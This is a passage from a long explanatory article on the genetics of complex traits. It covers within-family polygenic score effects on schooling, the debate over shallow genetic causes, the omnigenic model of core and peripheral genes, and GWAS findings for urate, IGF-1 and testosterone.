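| A | +1 | 0 | 14 + 0 + 0.8 = 14.8 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 14 + 0 − 0.8 = 13.2 |
| B | −1 | −2 | 14 − 1.0 − 0.8 = 12.2 |

A line fitted to all four children, ignoring families, has a slope of 0.9 years of schooling per point. Within each family, the siblings differ by two points and one year of schooling, or 0.5 years per point. The parental contribution is the same for both siblings, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. Geneticists call the 0.5 the direct effect and the 0.9 the population effect. The two children with a score of zero differ by 1.6 years of schooling, none of it due to their own scores.

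The ratio of direct to population effect in this example, 0.556, is the one Okbay and colleagues found in about 53,000 people with genotyped siblings and 3,500 with both parents genotyped, from Britain and Sweden. Variance explained depends on the square of the effect, so only 31% of the variance the score explains is due to direct effects. If the ratio also holds in the American samples, direct effects account for 4% to 5% of the variance in schooling, compared with 12% to 16% for the whole score. For other traits' scores, the direct effect was much closer to the population effect.

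| Score and trait | Direct effect / population effect | Share of explained variance due to direct effects |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.962 | 93% |
| Height | 0.910 | 83% |
| Cognitive performance | 0.824 | 68% |
| Years of schooling | 0.556 | 31% |

*Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* reports a similar contrast. For grades in the GCSE, the exams English pupils take at about 16, prediction was 48.9% weaker within families than between families. For height it was 11.8% weaker, a difference that was not statistically significant.

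Sibling comparisons can be biased because siblings can affect each other. If a child who does well at school helps a brother or sister with homework, the gap between them shrinks and the comparison underestimates the direct effect. Okbay and colleagues report that existing estimates of these sibling effects are small. They also caution that the direct effect of the score is not the total direct effect of people's genes on schooling. The score's weights come from a GWAS of the general population, so they partly reflect family circumstances. Weights estimated within families might capture more of the direct effects.

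### Where the score loses accuracy

In people of African ancestry, the score explained 1.3% of the variance in schooling in the older American sample and 2.3% in the younger one. That is 11% and 15% of its accuracy in people of European ancestry. In two earlier comparisons, the corresponding averages across many traits were 22% and 36%.

Part of the loss of accuracy comes from differences in linkage disequilibrium and allele frequency, as it does for height. Okbay and colleagues calculated how much these differences alone should reduce accuracy in the UK Biobank and found that the actual loss was greater. The discrepancy was larger than earlier work had found for height, body-mass index and six other traits. They list differences in environment, in mate choice and in how genes and environments are correlated among the possible reasons. If much of a score's predictive power comes from the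 way alleles and family circumstances are correlated in one population, there is little reason to expect it to work in another. For the same reason, average scores are not a guide to differences in schooling between ancestry groups.

Accuracy also varies among people of the same ancestry. In *Predicting educational achievement from DNA*, Selzam, Krapohl and colleagues (2016) applied an earlier score to 5,825 British pupils tested at 7, 12 and 16. The score explained more of the variance in achievement as the pupils got older, reaching 9% at 16. However, it explained at most 4% of the variance in total years of schooling. The gap between 15.8% and 12.0% in the two American samples may reflect a difference between generations, but the samples differ in other ways too.

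In the older sample, Okbay and colleagues found that a score built from the X chromosome alone explained 0.29% of the variance in men and 0.10% in women. The variants seem to have almost the same effects in both sexes, with a genetic correlation of 0.94. Some difference in accuracy is expected because men have one X chromosome, while women have two, whose effects tend to average out.

A score's accuracy also depends on how much the sample varies. Okbay and colleagues had a third American sample, of people who graduated from Wisconsin high schools in 1957, but did not use it to measure accuracy for schooling because everyone in it had at least finished high school. Narrowing the range of social backgrounds should also reduce accuracy. Krapohl and Plomin found that common variants could account for half of the correlation between exam results and family status, so a sample of children from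 families of similar status would lack some of the variation that the score captures.

### Weak and strong genetic explanation

The psychologist Turkheimer (2016), in *Weak Genetic Explanation 20 Years Later*, thinks that a score like this explains why some people stay in school longer only in a weak sense. A weak genetic explanation shows only that genetic differences are correlated, by one route or another, with differences in a trait, while a strong one traces the difference to a specific genetic mechanism. In Huntington's disease, for example, a mutation in a single gene accounts for both the dementia and the involuntary movements. Divorce is heritable in the weak sense, but Turkheimer does not expect couples ever to take a genetic test to understand their marital difficulties. He compares such findings to the discovery that cities with similar demographics have similar crime rates, which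 would let us speak of a "demographic influence" on crime without knowing how crime arises.

Turkheimer's case rests on what he calls the phenotypic null hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, genetic data can show that a behaviour is heritable, but they usually have the same structure as the behaviour itself, so studying the genes adds little else. Personality researchers, for example, spent decades looking for a distinctive genetic structure, but when they analysed the genetic variance they found the same five factors that questionnaires had already produced. Applied to GWAS, the hypothesis predicts many tiny associations that depend on context and never lead to a theory of development. Turkheimer expected this to hold however many people geneticists sequenced, because schooling is not a discernible entity at the genetic level.

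He was too pessimistic about replication. He described GWAS as a high-tech version of p-hacking, the practice of searching data until something turns out significant, and warned that some of the associations would fail to replicate. Okbay and colleagues found that the associations from the previous study replicated in new data at roughly the rate statistical theory predicts. But his main argument is compatible with real associations, which he regarded as inevitable, because a list of 3,952 reliable variants can still be a weak explanation of educational attainment.

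### Shallow causes

Madole and Harden (2023), in *Building causal knowledge in behavior genetics*, argue that there is a useful kind of knowledge that is more than a correlation but less than a mechanism. On their account, a cause is something that would change the outcome if it were changed. Randomised trials identify causes in this sense, and so do comparisons within families, where chance assigns the alleles.

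Madole and Harden compare genetic effects with those of a preschool programme in Ypsilanti, Michigan, which randomly assigned disadvantaged children to two years of intensive teaching in the 1960s. By the age of 40, those who had attended had less than half as many arrests as the control group. Yet three of the six participants with the most criminal charges had attended, and nobody knows how the programme worked. Madole and Harden call this kind of cause shallow because its effects differ from person to person and depend on other causes, and because knowing about it does not explain how it produces them. They think that genetic effects estimated within families are real but shallow in the same ways.

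This defence covers only the direct effect, which accounts for less than a third of the variance that the education score explains. Within that limit, it is a good answer to the objection that the score is merely a correlation. Madole and Harden also argue that shallow knowledge can lead to deeper knowledge. Lithium, for example, works for fewer than one in three patients with bipolar disorder, and after 70 years its mechanism is still largely unknown. But because doctors knew that it worked for some patients, researchers could compare them with those it didn't help, and they found a difference in how easily certain neurons in the hippocampus fire.

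Lithium, however, is a single substance. In one of 23 published commentaries, Lynch and colleagues likened a polygenic score to a drug with thousands of weak ingredients that vary at random from pill to pill. Since people with the same score can have different alleles, there may be no common pathway to trace. In their reply, *Causal complexity in human research*, Madole and Harden (2023) point out that social interventions are just as mixed. Therapists adapt every session to the patient, and the Michigan programme combined classes, home visits and parents' groups. This shows that genetics is in the same position as much of social science, but it does not make the pathways easier to find. Madole and Harden accept that tracing them will be very difficult, but not that it is impossible.

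Critics also doubted that the knowledge is useful. Nobody proposes to change people's genes to keep them in school, and Turkheimer noted in his commentary that the within-family effect accounts for under 5% of the variance. Madole and Harden answer that 5% is large by the standards of the field. They convert it to a difference of 0.46 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. By comparison, Swedish children adopted into better-off homes gained 0.34 standard deviations in IQ over siblings who stayed behind, and the median effect in a review of US-funded education projects was 0.03. The conversion makes the effect look larger because it corresponds to comparing people whose scores are two standard deviations apart. A difference of one standard deviation in the score is associated with about 0.22 standard deviations of schooling.

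Researchers disagree less about using genetic data as a control. If children whose mothers speak to them in complex sentences do better at school, the reason may be the sentences or the genes they share with their mothers. Turkheimer gives this example himself and considers this use of genetic data the most important contribution of behaviour genetics to social science.

A direct genetic effect can run through other people's behaviour, which makes its mechanism harder to infer. The blog post *Heritability* quotes Turkheimer's version of a thought experiment by the sociologist Christopher Jencks. In an imaginary society, families neglect red-haired children, other children bully them and schools discriminate against them. Alleles for red hair would then be associated with low IQ scores. Comparing siblings would not remove the association, because a red-haired child would fare worse than a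 dark-haired sibling. By Madole and Harden's standard, the alleles would be real causes of low scores, although the sensible remedy would be to stop mistreating the children.

Madole and Harden accept that genes often work through society, and argue that the same is true of diseases. A single-gene disorder can destroy a person's sight, but lawmakers decide how poor sight must be to count as legal blindness. This is a fair defence of calling the alleles causes, but it also means that a direct effect on schooling could arise through the brain, a child's appearance or how teachers respond to either, and the score does not distinguish between these.

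### A tool built for prediction

The philosopher Serpico (2023), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, judges polygenic scores by their purpose. Researchers choose which variants to include by trying several significance thresholds and keeping the set that predicts best, so the procedure doesn't favour variants whose function is understood. The scores also rest on idealisations, which are assumptions that deliberately misrepresent a system for practical or scientific purposes. Serpico examines three: that the effects of variants add up, that genetic risk follows a bell curve, and that single-letter variants are the right level for studying genetic differences.

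Additivity is an idealisation that entered genetics as part of a theory of how traits vary in populations. Polygenic scores now use it to predict individuals' traits. An idealisation can be legitimate for one purpose but not another, and Serpico argues that each new use needs its own justification.

The additive assumption seems to reduce the accuracy of schooling predictions very little. Okbay and colleagues tested for dominance, one way that assumption can fail, in 2.6 million people. They found no variant with a significant dominance effect, and the combined contribution of dominance at common variants was indistinguishable from zero. They did not test for interactions between different genes, which they think are probably small.

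People also want to use scores in precision medicine to choose treatments for individuals, but Serpico argues that predictive accuracy alone cannot justify that use. He also notes that companies already market scores to patients undergoing in vitro fertilisation. A couple's embryos are siblings, so a score can distinguish between them only through direct genetic effects. For education, the accuracy measured in the general population would greatly exaggerate the benefit the couple could expect from choosing the embryo with the highest score.

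### Whether the genes fit together

If the variants behind a trait act through a common mechanism, the genes they affect should be related. In *The Coherence Problem*, Reimers, Craver and colleagues therefore ask whether the genes from a GWAS form a coherent story on their own. If they do, researchers could, at least in principle, learn about mechanisms from them. This makes Turkheimer's prediction testable. *Gloomy Prospects and Roller Coasters* (2022) distinguishes two reasons why coherence might be missing. A trait may be heterogeneous, with different people reaching the same outcome by different routes, or it may be complex, with many interacting parts along a single route. For example, people might leave school early because of poor eyesight, boredom or a family business, and a GWAS would pool the variants behind all three.

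Dozmorov, Cresswell and colleagues (2020), in *A method for estimating coherence of molecular mechanisms*, tried to measure coherence for 116 traits and diseases. They took the genes nearest to each trait's variants and used databases of protein interactions to count how many links each gene had to others on the list and how many to genes outside it. A line fitted to these counts is steep when most links lead outside. They then placed each slope b on a scale from random sets of genes to established biological pathways of similar size:

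coherence = (b_random − b) / (b_random − b_pathway)

If random sets had a slope of 10 and known pathways a slope of 2, a trait with a slope of 6.7 would have a coherence of 3.3 / 8, or 0.41. Intelligence-related traits did average 0.41, the lowest of any category, while metabolic traits averaged 0.86. In one of the databases, the result for educational attainment was indistinguishable from that of a random set of genes (p = 0.30).

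The ranking fits Turkheimer's expectation that coherent genetic accounts become less likely as behaviour becomes more complex. However, the coherence measure is a poor guide to whether a mechanism exists. The genes linked to coeliac disease also did not differ significantly from random genes in that database (p = 0.16), although the disease has a known mechanism, an immune reaction to gluten. Height, which is not a behaviour, also had low coherence. Some of the low coherence may be due to assigning each variant to the nearest gene. Dozmorov and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 10% of the contacts between regulatory DNA and the start of a gene involved the nearest gene.

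They acknowledge that low coherence could mean either that geneticists have not yet found the right genes or that genes matter less for the trait than other causes do. In the first case, coherence should rise as GWAS grow, and in the second it should stay low. Their gene lists predate the study of three million people, so repeating the calculation with that study's 3,952 variants would test which explanation holds for schooling.

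## Crohn's disease and schizophrenia: the omnigenic model

The genes on a GWAS list may look unrelated even when they all affect the trait. According to the omnigenic model, this is because most of them act only through a much smaller set of core genes. *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) proposed the model to account for data on height, schizophrenia, Crohn's disease (a chronic inflammation of the gut) and rheumatoid arthritis. The three diseases are easier to study than schooling because geneticists know which cells to examine. Earlier work had linked the GWAS signals for Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis to immune cells, and those for schizophrenia to the central nervous system.

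### Where the heritability lies

Before GWAS, many geneticists thought of a complex disease as a single-gene disease with more genes and smaller effects, so they expected each gene they found to lead them to the biology of the disease. Some genes did, including the strongest hits for Crohn's disease, which drew attention to autophagy, the process by which cells break down and recycle their own parts. But the strongest hits usually explain little of the variation in risk. *Omnigenic architecture of human complex traits* (Pritchard, 2018) reports that the 108 loci a 2014 GWAS found for schizophrenia account for about 10% of the explained variance.

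The rest of the signal is spread across almost the whole genome. Boyle and colleagues cite an estimate that between 71% and 100% of the genome's million-letter stretches contribute to the heritability of schizophrenia. Each stretch contains six or seven protein-coding genes on average, so the estimate does not mean that nearly every gene matters, but it is still hard to reconcile with a short list of disease pathways.

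Boyle and colleagues then looked for what the contributing regions had in common. A cell uses only part of its DNA, and the parts in use, known as active chromatin, differ between cell types. Using maps of active chromatin in ten groups of cell types, they sorted variants into classes and estimated how much each class contributed to heritability. Variants in DNA that was inactive in the relevant cells, such as immune cells for Crohn's disease, contributed little or nothing, even if other cells used that DNA. Variants in active DNA contributed about as much whether the region was active mainly in the relevant cells or in nearly all cells. These two classes differed significantly only for rheumatoid arthritis.

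Sorting by gene gave a similar result. In schizophrenia, variants near genes specific to the brain contributed more per variant than those near genes active throughout the body, but the second group is much larger and contributed more in total. Boyle and colleagues also grouped genes by function. The most enriched categories were expected, such as immune response for Crohn's disease and ion channels for schizophrenia, but the enrichment was modest. A category's share of heritability depended mostly on its size. For all three diseases, the largest contributor was the largest category, protein binding, which is barely informative about any disease.

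Poor records of what genes do could produce such a pattern. Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, doubt this is the main reason, because results from laboratory screens that disable genes one at a time often show much stronger enrichment when analyzed with the same records.

Rare variants also show more clearly than common ones which biological functions are involved. In schizophrenia, rare deletions and duplications of DNA occur disproportionately in genes for synapses, the connections between neurons (p = 2.8×10⁻¹¹). The 108 GWAS loci included some of these genes, but no functional category was significantly enriched. Boyle and colleagues concluded that rare-variant studies tend to find genes with a more direct role in the disease. Later work by Spence and colleagues on gene rankings implies that tests of rare, damaging variants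 favour genes specific to one trait, which may explain part of the contrast.

### Core and peripheral genes

In the omnigenic model, a modest number of genes, called core genes, affect a disease directly. A likely example for schizophrenia is *C4*, which influences how the developing brain prunes its synapses. Mutations that disable a core gene should have the strongest effects on risk.

All other genes active in the relevant cells are peripheral, and they affect the disease only by regulating core genes. The protein from one gene can switch another gene on, chemically modify another protein or change where in the cell that protein goes. Boyle and colleagues proposed that this regulation forms a "small world", a network of dense local clusters with enough long-range links that any two points are only a few steps apart. Almost any active gene would then be a few steps from a core gene, so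 a variant that slightly changes a peripheral gene's activity would also slightly change the activity of some core genes, and with it the risk of disease. Because peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more, their small contributions can add up to more than the larger contributions of the core genes.

The same reasoning predicts widespread pleiotropy. A variant that disturbs regulation in neurons should have some effect on every trait that depends on those neurons. Two such traits could share thousands of causal variants without being genetically correlated if their core genes are in different parts of the network, because a variant that raises one trait would be as likely to lower the other as to raise it.

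In 2017, dense regulation was the assumption with the least direct support. Small-world networks are common elsewhere, but Boyle and colleagues acknowledged that very little was known about how weak effects spread through a cell. *Genetics of trans-regulatory variation in gene expression* offers some support from yeast, where it found single loci that alter the activity of most genes in the genome. However, 90% of the long-distance effects in that study came from such loci, which suggests that the network has a limited number of influential points. Nobody yet knows whether human cells are similar.

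### A formula for indirect effects

Liu and colleagues turned the model into equations. They define a core gene as one whose product affects the trait directly and not through the regulation of another gene. If xⱼ is the expression of core gene j in a particular person (roughly, how much RNA or protein the cells make from it) and x̄ⱼ is the population average, the person's trait value is

Y = Ȳ + γ₁(x₁ − x̄₁) + γ₂(x₂ − x̄₂) + … + γₘ(xₘ − x̄ₘ) + ε

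Here Ȳ is the average trait value, m is the number of core genes, γⱼ is the change in the trait per unit of expression of gene j, and ε covers the environment and chance. Peripheral genes do not appear because they have no direct effect on the trait and affect it only through the x values. Liu and colleagues chose a linear equation with no interaction terms as the simplest possible assumption.

Two kinds of variants change the expression of a core gene. Some lie near the gene and act on it locally, or in cis. Others lie elsewhere in the genome and act in trans, usually by way of other genes. Let Nⱼ be the variance in the expression of gene j due to nearby variants, Dⱼ the variance due to distant ones, and Cⱼₖ the genetic covariance of genes j and k, which is positive when the same variants tend to raise or lower both. The genetic variance of the trait is then

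Σⱼ γⱼ²Nⱼ + Σⱼ γⱼ²Dⱼ + Σⱼ≠ₖ γⱼγₖCⱼₖ

Only the first sum comes from variants near the core genes. The second comes from distant variants, and so does the third unless two core genes are neighbours.

The relative size of N and D is therefore crucial. Liu and colleagues collected estimates from yeast, flies, mice and humans, in which distant variants accounted for between 61% and 88% of the heritability of gene expression. They use 70% as a round figure. Hardly any of these variants have been identified individually, and in blood samples from 913 people, only a handful of their effects reached significance. As with height in 2010, geneticists can estimate the total contribution without identifying most of the variants. Since the total is large and the individual effects are tiny, very many distant variants must influence a typical gene.

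Suppose a trait has ten core genes, which 1,000 variants elsewhere in the genome regulate, and every γ is 1. Suppose also that the genetic variance of each core gene's expression is 1, with 0.3 coming from a single nearby variant and 0.7 from the 1,000 distant ones, or 0.0007 from each.

If the distant variants push the core genes in unrelated directions, the covariances roughly cancel and the genetic variance of the trait is 3 + 7 = 10. A nearby variant explains 0.3 / 10, or 3%, of this variance, and a distant variant explains 10 × 0.0007 / 10, or 0.07%. The nearby variant explains about 43 times as much, so a GWAS would find it much sooner. But the thousand distant variants together explain 70% of the genetic variance, compared with 30% for the ten nearby ones.

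The share near the core genes shrinks further if the same variants regulate many core genes in a coordinated way. If a variant raises each of ten core genes by 0.01, it raises the trait by 0.1. If the ten effects were in random directions, they would partly cancel, and the typical result would be about 0.03 (0.01 × √10). Coordination therefore makes the variant's contribution to the variance about ten times as large. In the formula, this extra variance appears in the third sum, which has m(m − 1) terms, while the other sums have m terms each. The table shows the result for a modest covariance of 0.1.

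| Core genes | Covariance per pair | From nearby variants | From distant variants | From covariances | Share near core genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 30 | 70 | 990 | 3% |

Liu and colleagues think that coordinated regulation is likely, in which case nearly all of a trait's heritability would come from distant variants. The evidence for coordinated regulation is thin. In published data on blood, the tenth of gene pairs with the most strongly correlated expression had an average genetic correlation of 0.12, which is large enough to matter. But across all pairs, positive and negative correlations were about equally common. The third sum is large only if core genes depart from this pattern, or if pairs with opposite regulation also tend to have opposite effects on the trait. The prediction of about 30% requires neither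 condition, but it assumes that nearby variants account for a typical share of core genes' variation.

LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk of heart disease, shows this pattern in a trait with well-known biology. Ten genes cause single-gene disorders of LDL levels, which makes them good candidates for core genes. Seven lie in the 57 regions that one GWAS linked to LDL levels. The 57 regions explain about 20% of the heritability, while all the variants in current GWAS explain about 80%. The GWAS hits thus identified relevant biology even though most of the heritability lay outside those regions.

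The equations also give the effect size of a single variant. If the variant changes the expression of core gene j by αⱼ, its total effect on the trait is α₁γ₁ + α₂γ₂ + … + αₘγₘ. A GWAS measures only this total, so a variant with an effect of 0.02 might act strongly on one core gene, or weakly on fifty in conflicting directions.

### Do core genes exist?

The strongest objection came in 2018, a year after the original paper, when Naomi Wray, a quantitative geneticist at the University of Queensland, and her colleagues argued that the existence of core genes was an unwarranted assumption and that researchers should let the data on each disease guide them. Quanta Magazine's *Theory Suggests That All Genes Affect Every Complex Trait* (2018) reports that Wray accepts that a few conditions have a core gene. In Huntington's disease, one gene causes the illness and other loci seem to influence when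 it begins, even among patients with the same mutation. For most common diseases, however, she considers the idea of a small set of identifiable core genes misleading. These diseases may arise from disturbances at innumerable loci, none of them central, together with the environment.

Wray's objection exposes a gap in the original argument. The observations about Crohn's disease and schizophrenia show that heritability is diffuse and depends on DNA active in the relevant cells, but not that the effects pass through a small set of genes. The findings on rare variants suggest that some genes affect the disease more directly than others, but a gene can have a large effect without all the other effects having to pass through it.

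Boyle and colleagues had conceded much of this in their original 2017 paper. They asked whether the distinction was useful and suggested that some diseases might have no core genes, because the combined activity of all genes could set the state of a cell and thereby the risk. In *The Omnigenic Model*, a reply to earlier commentaries, Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) called this alternative plausible and compatible with their own. They were less persuaded that schizophrenia looks complex because doctors apply one diagnosis to several distinct diseases. Merging a handful of diseases, they argued, could not account for the huge number of genes involved unless each disease was already highly polygenic.

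Liu and colleagues don't address Wray's critique directly in the 2019 paper, but they partly concede the point about the number of core genes. They expect schizophrenia to have a very large number of them, none with a large effect. The model's equations work just as well with a thousand core genes as with ten, but a thousand would weaken its practical appeal, which was the hope that a short list of genes would explain the disease. With that many core genes, most of what Wray says about schizophrenia would be true even if the omnigenic model were correct.

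### A division or a gradient

The 2017 paper allowed that genes might fall on a graduated scale from core to peripheral. The 2019 definition divided them strictly into two groups, and some well-studied genes fit it badly. *PCSK9*, for example, is the target of effective cholesterol-lowering drugs. Its protein breaks down the receptor that removes LDL from the blood, so the gene acts by regulating another gene's product. The definition therefore makes it peripheral, although Liu and colleagues admit that it is tempting to call it core.

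They use the term "peripheral master regulator" for a gene that controls many core genes at once. A variant near *KLF14*, for example, influences the risk of type 2 diabetes and affects the expression of 385 other genes in fat tissue. A peripheral gene can therefore be among the strongest GWAS hits for a disease. Conversely, GWAS can miss a gene that fits the definition of a core gene. Subirana-Granés and colleagues describe an experiment in liver cells that identified *ACACA* as a gene that raises lipid levels, but the GWAS catalogue lists no association between it and lipids.

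The two descriptions are compatible if one concerns whether a gene acts on a trait directly and the other concerns how much the gene matters. The first is a yes-or-no question once someone has decided what counts as direct, while the second is a question of degree. The descriptions seem to conflict when readers treat "core" as a synonym for "important", as the intuitive version of the model encourages them to do.

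The strict definition is at least testable. Once the sequence and expression of every core gene are known, information about peripheral genes should not improve the prediction of the trait. To test this, researchers would need a complete list of core genes and would have to measure expression in the right cells at the right time, which for schizophrenia may be in the brain before birth. If peripheral genes still improved the prediction, a defender of the model could say that the list was incomplete.

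In its strongest form, the omnigenic model claims that every variant that alters gene regulation in the relevant cells has some effect on the disease. No study can prove that an effect is exactly zero, but the data on height already make this claim doubtful. In 2017, Boyle and colleagues estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect height and that most 100,000-letter stretches of the genome contain at least one. Yengo and colleagues later found that about a fifth of the genome contains essentially all of the SNP-based heritability of height. Subirana-Granés and colleagues take this as evidence that not all genes play a role in height. The later finding contradicts the 2017 estimate of how widely the variants are spread, but it doesn't affect the claim that most heritability comes from peripheral genes, because a fifth of the genome can still contain thousands of them.

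If that second claim is right, then for a trait with well-established core genes, the variants near those genes should explain no more than roughly 30% of the heritability. A share of 60% would be hard to reconcile with the claim, since adding more core genes to the list could only increase it. *Genome-wide aggregated trans-effects on risk of type 1 diabetes* derives another prediction. If distant variants account for most of the variation in a core gene's expression, their combined effect on that gene should be more strongly associated with the disease than the effect of nearby variants. The disagreement is about amounts, so qualitative support can't settle it. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits*, for instance, finds that peripheral genes commonly act together on core genes, but leaves the size of the effects to future work.

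### Associated genes as drug targets

Pritchard told Quanta Magazine that reviewers had cited the omnigenic paper, which proposes that most GWAS hits are peripheral, when they rejected funding applications for new GWAS. He considers this a misreading, since the model explains why GWAS is hard and does not imply that researchers should stop. High polygenicity need not prevent treatment. In *Challenges in understanding common disease*, a 2017 interview, a quantitative geneticist notes that statins work well even though thousands of variants influence both cholesterol and heart disease. A drug's success depends on whether changing one particular protein helps the patient.

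Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, measured how useful genetic associations have been for choosing drug targets. They collected 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from development programmes started since 2000. They counted a pair as genetically supported if a human study had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar trait, and 7.3% of the pairs met this definition. Among the pairs that reached clinical trials, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to lead to an approved drug. The advantage was greatest in phase 2 and 3 trials, which test whether a drug works.

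The size of the genetic effect made no detectable difference. This makes sense because a common variant usually changes a gene's activity only slightly, whereas a drug can change it much more. For example, common variants near *HMGCR* have only small effects on cholesterol, but statins work by blocking the enzyme that this gene encodes. A gene with a weak association can therefore be a good drug target, whether it is core or peripheral.

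Knowing which gene is responsible mattered more. The success ratio rose with confidence that a GWAS signal belonged to the gene in question, and it reached 3.7 for genes that cause single-gene disorders. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, had also found that approval was more than twice as likely when the causal gene was clear. In the later study, most of the genetic evidence appeared only after the drug programme had begun. King and colleagues partly address this weakness, because they found that genetic evidence available beforehand also predicted success for single-gene disorders.

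A higher success rate among drugs already in trials does not mean that a newly associated gene is likely to yield a drug. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that four of the 19 genes that cause related single-gene disorders (21%) are targets of approved diabetes drugs. Of the 217 genes that GWAS had linked to the disease before 2020, only one was the target of an approved drug without also having single-gene evidence. Larger studies have since added 645 genes, including the targets of two more approved drugs. The yield per gene has stayed well below 1%, and for most of the other genes nobody knows whether a drug should raise their activity, lower it or not target them at all.

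## Urate and haemoglobin: testing the model where the biology is known

For most diseases, geneticists cannot measure how much heritability lies near the core genes, because they do not know which genes those are. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by studying three molecules in the blood whose biology was well understood. These were urate, a waste product that the kidneys remove; IGF-1 (insulin-like growth factor 1), a protein that relays the signal of growth hormone to tissues throughout the body; and testosterone. Databases and earlier reviews listed the genes that make, transport or control each molecule, so the researchers could check whether the GWAS signals fell near those genes.

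### Urate and the kidneys

The body produces urate when it breaks down purines, which include two of the building blocks of DNA. Transporter proteins in the kidneys move urate between the blood and the urine. If too much urate stays in the blood, it can form crystals in the joints and cause gout.

The GWAS of urate covered 318,526 people and found 222 independent signals. Eight of the ten genes known to help transport urate in the kidneys lay within 100,000 DNA letters of a signal, and six of the ten strongest signals were near one of these genes. The two genes without a nearby signal make proteins that carry molecules other than urate. These molecules help a urate transporter work faster, so the two genes may affect urate less directly. Geneticists had first identified some of the transporters through earlier, smaller GWAS of urate, which makes the match a little less impressive.

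The heritability was also concentrated in DNA active in the kidneys. Variants there contributed 29 times as much as the average variant. Variants in DNA active in other tissues contributed about 8 times as much as the average, but most of this excess disappeared when Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues left out the regions that are also active in the kidneys.

Genes for the enzymes that produce urate had only 2.1 times as many nearby hits as expected. People's urate levels therefore seem to differ mainly because their kidneys clear urate at different rates, and less because their bodies make different amounts. The GWAS could support this conclusion about mechanism only because biochemists had already worked out both pathways.

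Another five of the top signals lie near genes that control kidney and liver development. One is a variant that alters the HNF4A protein, and laboratory work has shown that the altered protein regulates the transporter gene *ABCG2* differently. In terms of the omnigenic model, *HNF4A* looks like a peripheral master regulator.

### A growth factor and a sex hormone

The GWAS of IGF-1 found 354 signals in about 317,000 people. The pituitary gland releases growth hormone, which causes the liver to release IGF-1 into the blood, where other proteins bind it. Signals lay near 14 of the 32 genes that control the release of growth hormone, 10 of the 14 that control the release of IGF-1, and 10 of the 18 that affect its balance in the blood. Signals also lay near 9 of the 31 genes in a pathway that IGF-1 activates. Variation in that pathway should affect IGF-1 levels only if the pathway feeds back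 on IGF-1 production, so the result suggests a feedback loop.

The results for testosterone differed so much between men and women that Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues consider male and female testosterone genetically unrelated traits. They found 79 signals in 142,778 women and 127 in 146,339 men, and the variants' effects in one sex were uncorrelated with their effects in the other. For urate, the effects in the two sexes were highly correlated.

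In women, six of the strongest signals were near genes involved in making testosterone. In men, the largest group of signals consisted of eight variants that affect SHBG, a protein that binds roughly half of the testosterone in the blood and makes it unavailable to tissues. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues explain the contrast with a feedback loop that operates mainly in men:

1. More SHBG leaves less free testosterone in the blood.
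2. The brain responds to the shortage, and the pituitary gland releases more luteinising hormone.
3. This hormone stimulates the testes to make more testosterone, so the total level rises.

In women, the adrenal glands produce about half of the testosterone, and luteinising hormone does not control them. Women's testosterone levels are also too low to inhibit the brain's signal effectively. If this explanation is right, variants that raise luteinising hormone should raise testosterone in men but not in women. A GWAS of 10,255 people was consistent with this, with a genetic correlation of 0.27 in men (p = 0.026) and 0.08 in women (p = 0.49). But with so few people, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

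### Most of the heritability is elsewhere

The core genes stand out clearly but account for little of the heritability. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues divided the genome into 1,701 blocks, estimated each block's SNP-based heritability, and added up the estimates for blocks containing genes from the lead pathways. Those pathways accounted for about 1% to 11% of the total. The one exception was the region around the transporter gene *SLC2A9*, which alone accounted for 20% of the SNP-based heritability of urate. The remaining heritability was spread almost evenly across the genome.

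These shares are approximate. The method assigns all the heritability in a block to a pathway, even if some of it comes from unrelated variants, which makes the shares too high. Any core genes missing from the lists would make them too low.

The omnigenic model's limit for such shares was roughly 30%. *Regulatory network topology and the genetic architecture of gene expression* analyses newer blood data from 1,497 people and finds that nearby variants account for a median of 28% of the heritability of expression across 5,902 genes, which supports this figure. The shares for IGF-1 and testosterone are well below the limit. For urate, *SLC2A9* and the other core genes have a combined share of at most about 31%, which is close to the limit.

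A variant correlated with many neighbours is more likely to show an association with a trait, since any of those neighbours could be causal. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues used this pattern to estimate how many variants affect each trait. They simulated traits with different numbers of causal variants and looked for the number that best reproduced the pattern. The estimates ranged from about 4,000 common variants for testosterone to about 12,000 for urate, compared with 80,000 for height. They consider these figures conservative, partly because causal variants probably cluster together, and simulations with clustering needed more causal variants to match the data.

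Common variants explain about 30% of the variance in urate. Divided among 12,000 variants, that is an average of 0.0025% each, so a GWAS would need about 1.2 million people to have a 50% chance of detecting an average one. Most of the variants must be weaker than average, because a few, such as those near *SLC2A9*, are much stronger.

Most of urate's heritability seems to act through the kidneys, so whatever spreads that heritability over 12,000 variants must happen largely there. Another possible explanation for polygenicity, that many traits result from several different processes, therefore does not explain urate well. Diabetes is an example of such a trait, since it depends on body fat, blood lipids and the cells that make insulin, each with its own genetic influences.

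Under the omnigenic model, this spread comes from peripheral genes that regulate the transporters. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues could not test this, because no study of distant regulatory effects in the relevant cells was large enough. They confirmed that these traits have core genes and that those genes contribute only a small share of the heritability, but they could not show that the rest passes through them.

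### Silencing genes one cell at a time

In Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease*, the geneticist Mineto Ota compares the results of association studies to a map that shows the start and end of a journey but no roads. Perturb-seq, an experimental method, can fill in some of the roads because it measures how each gene affects the activity of all the others.

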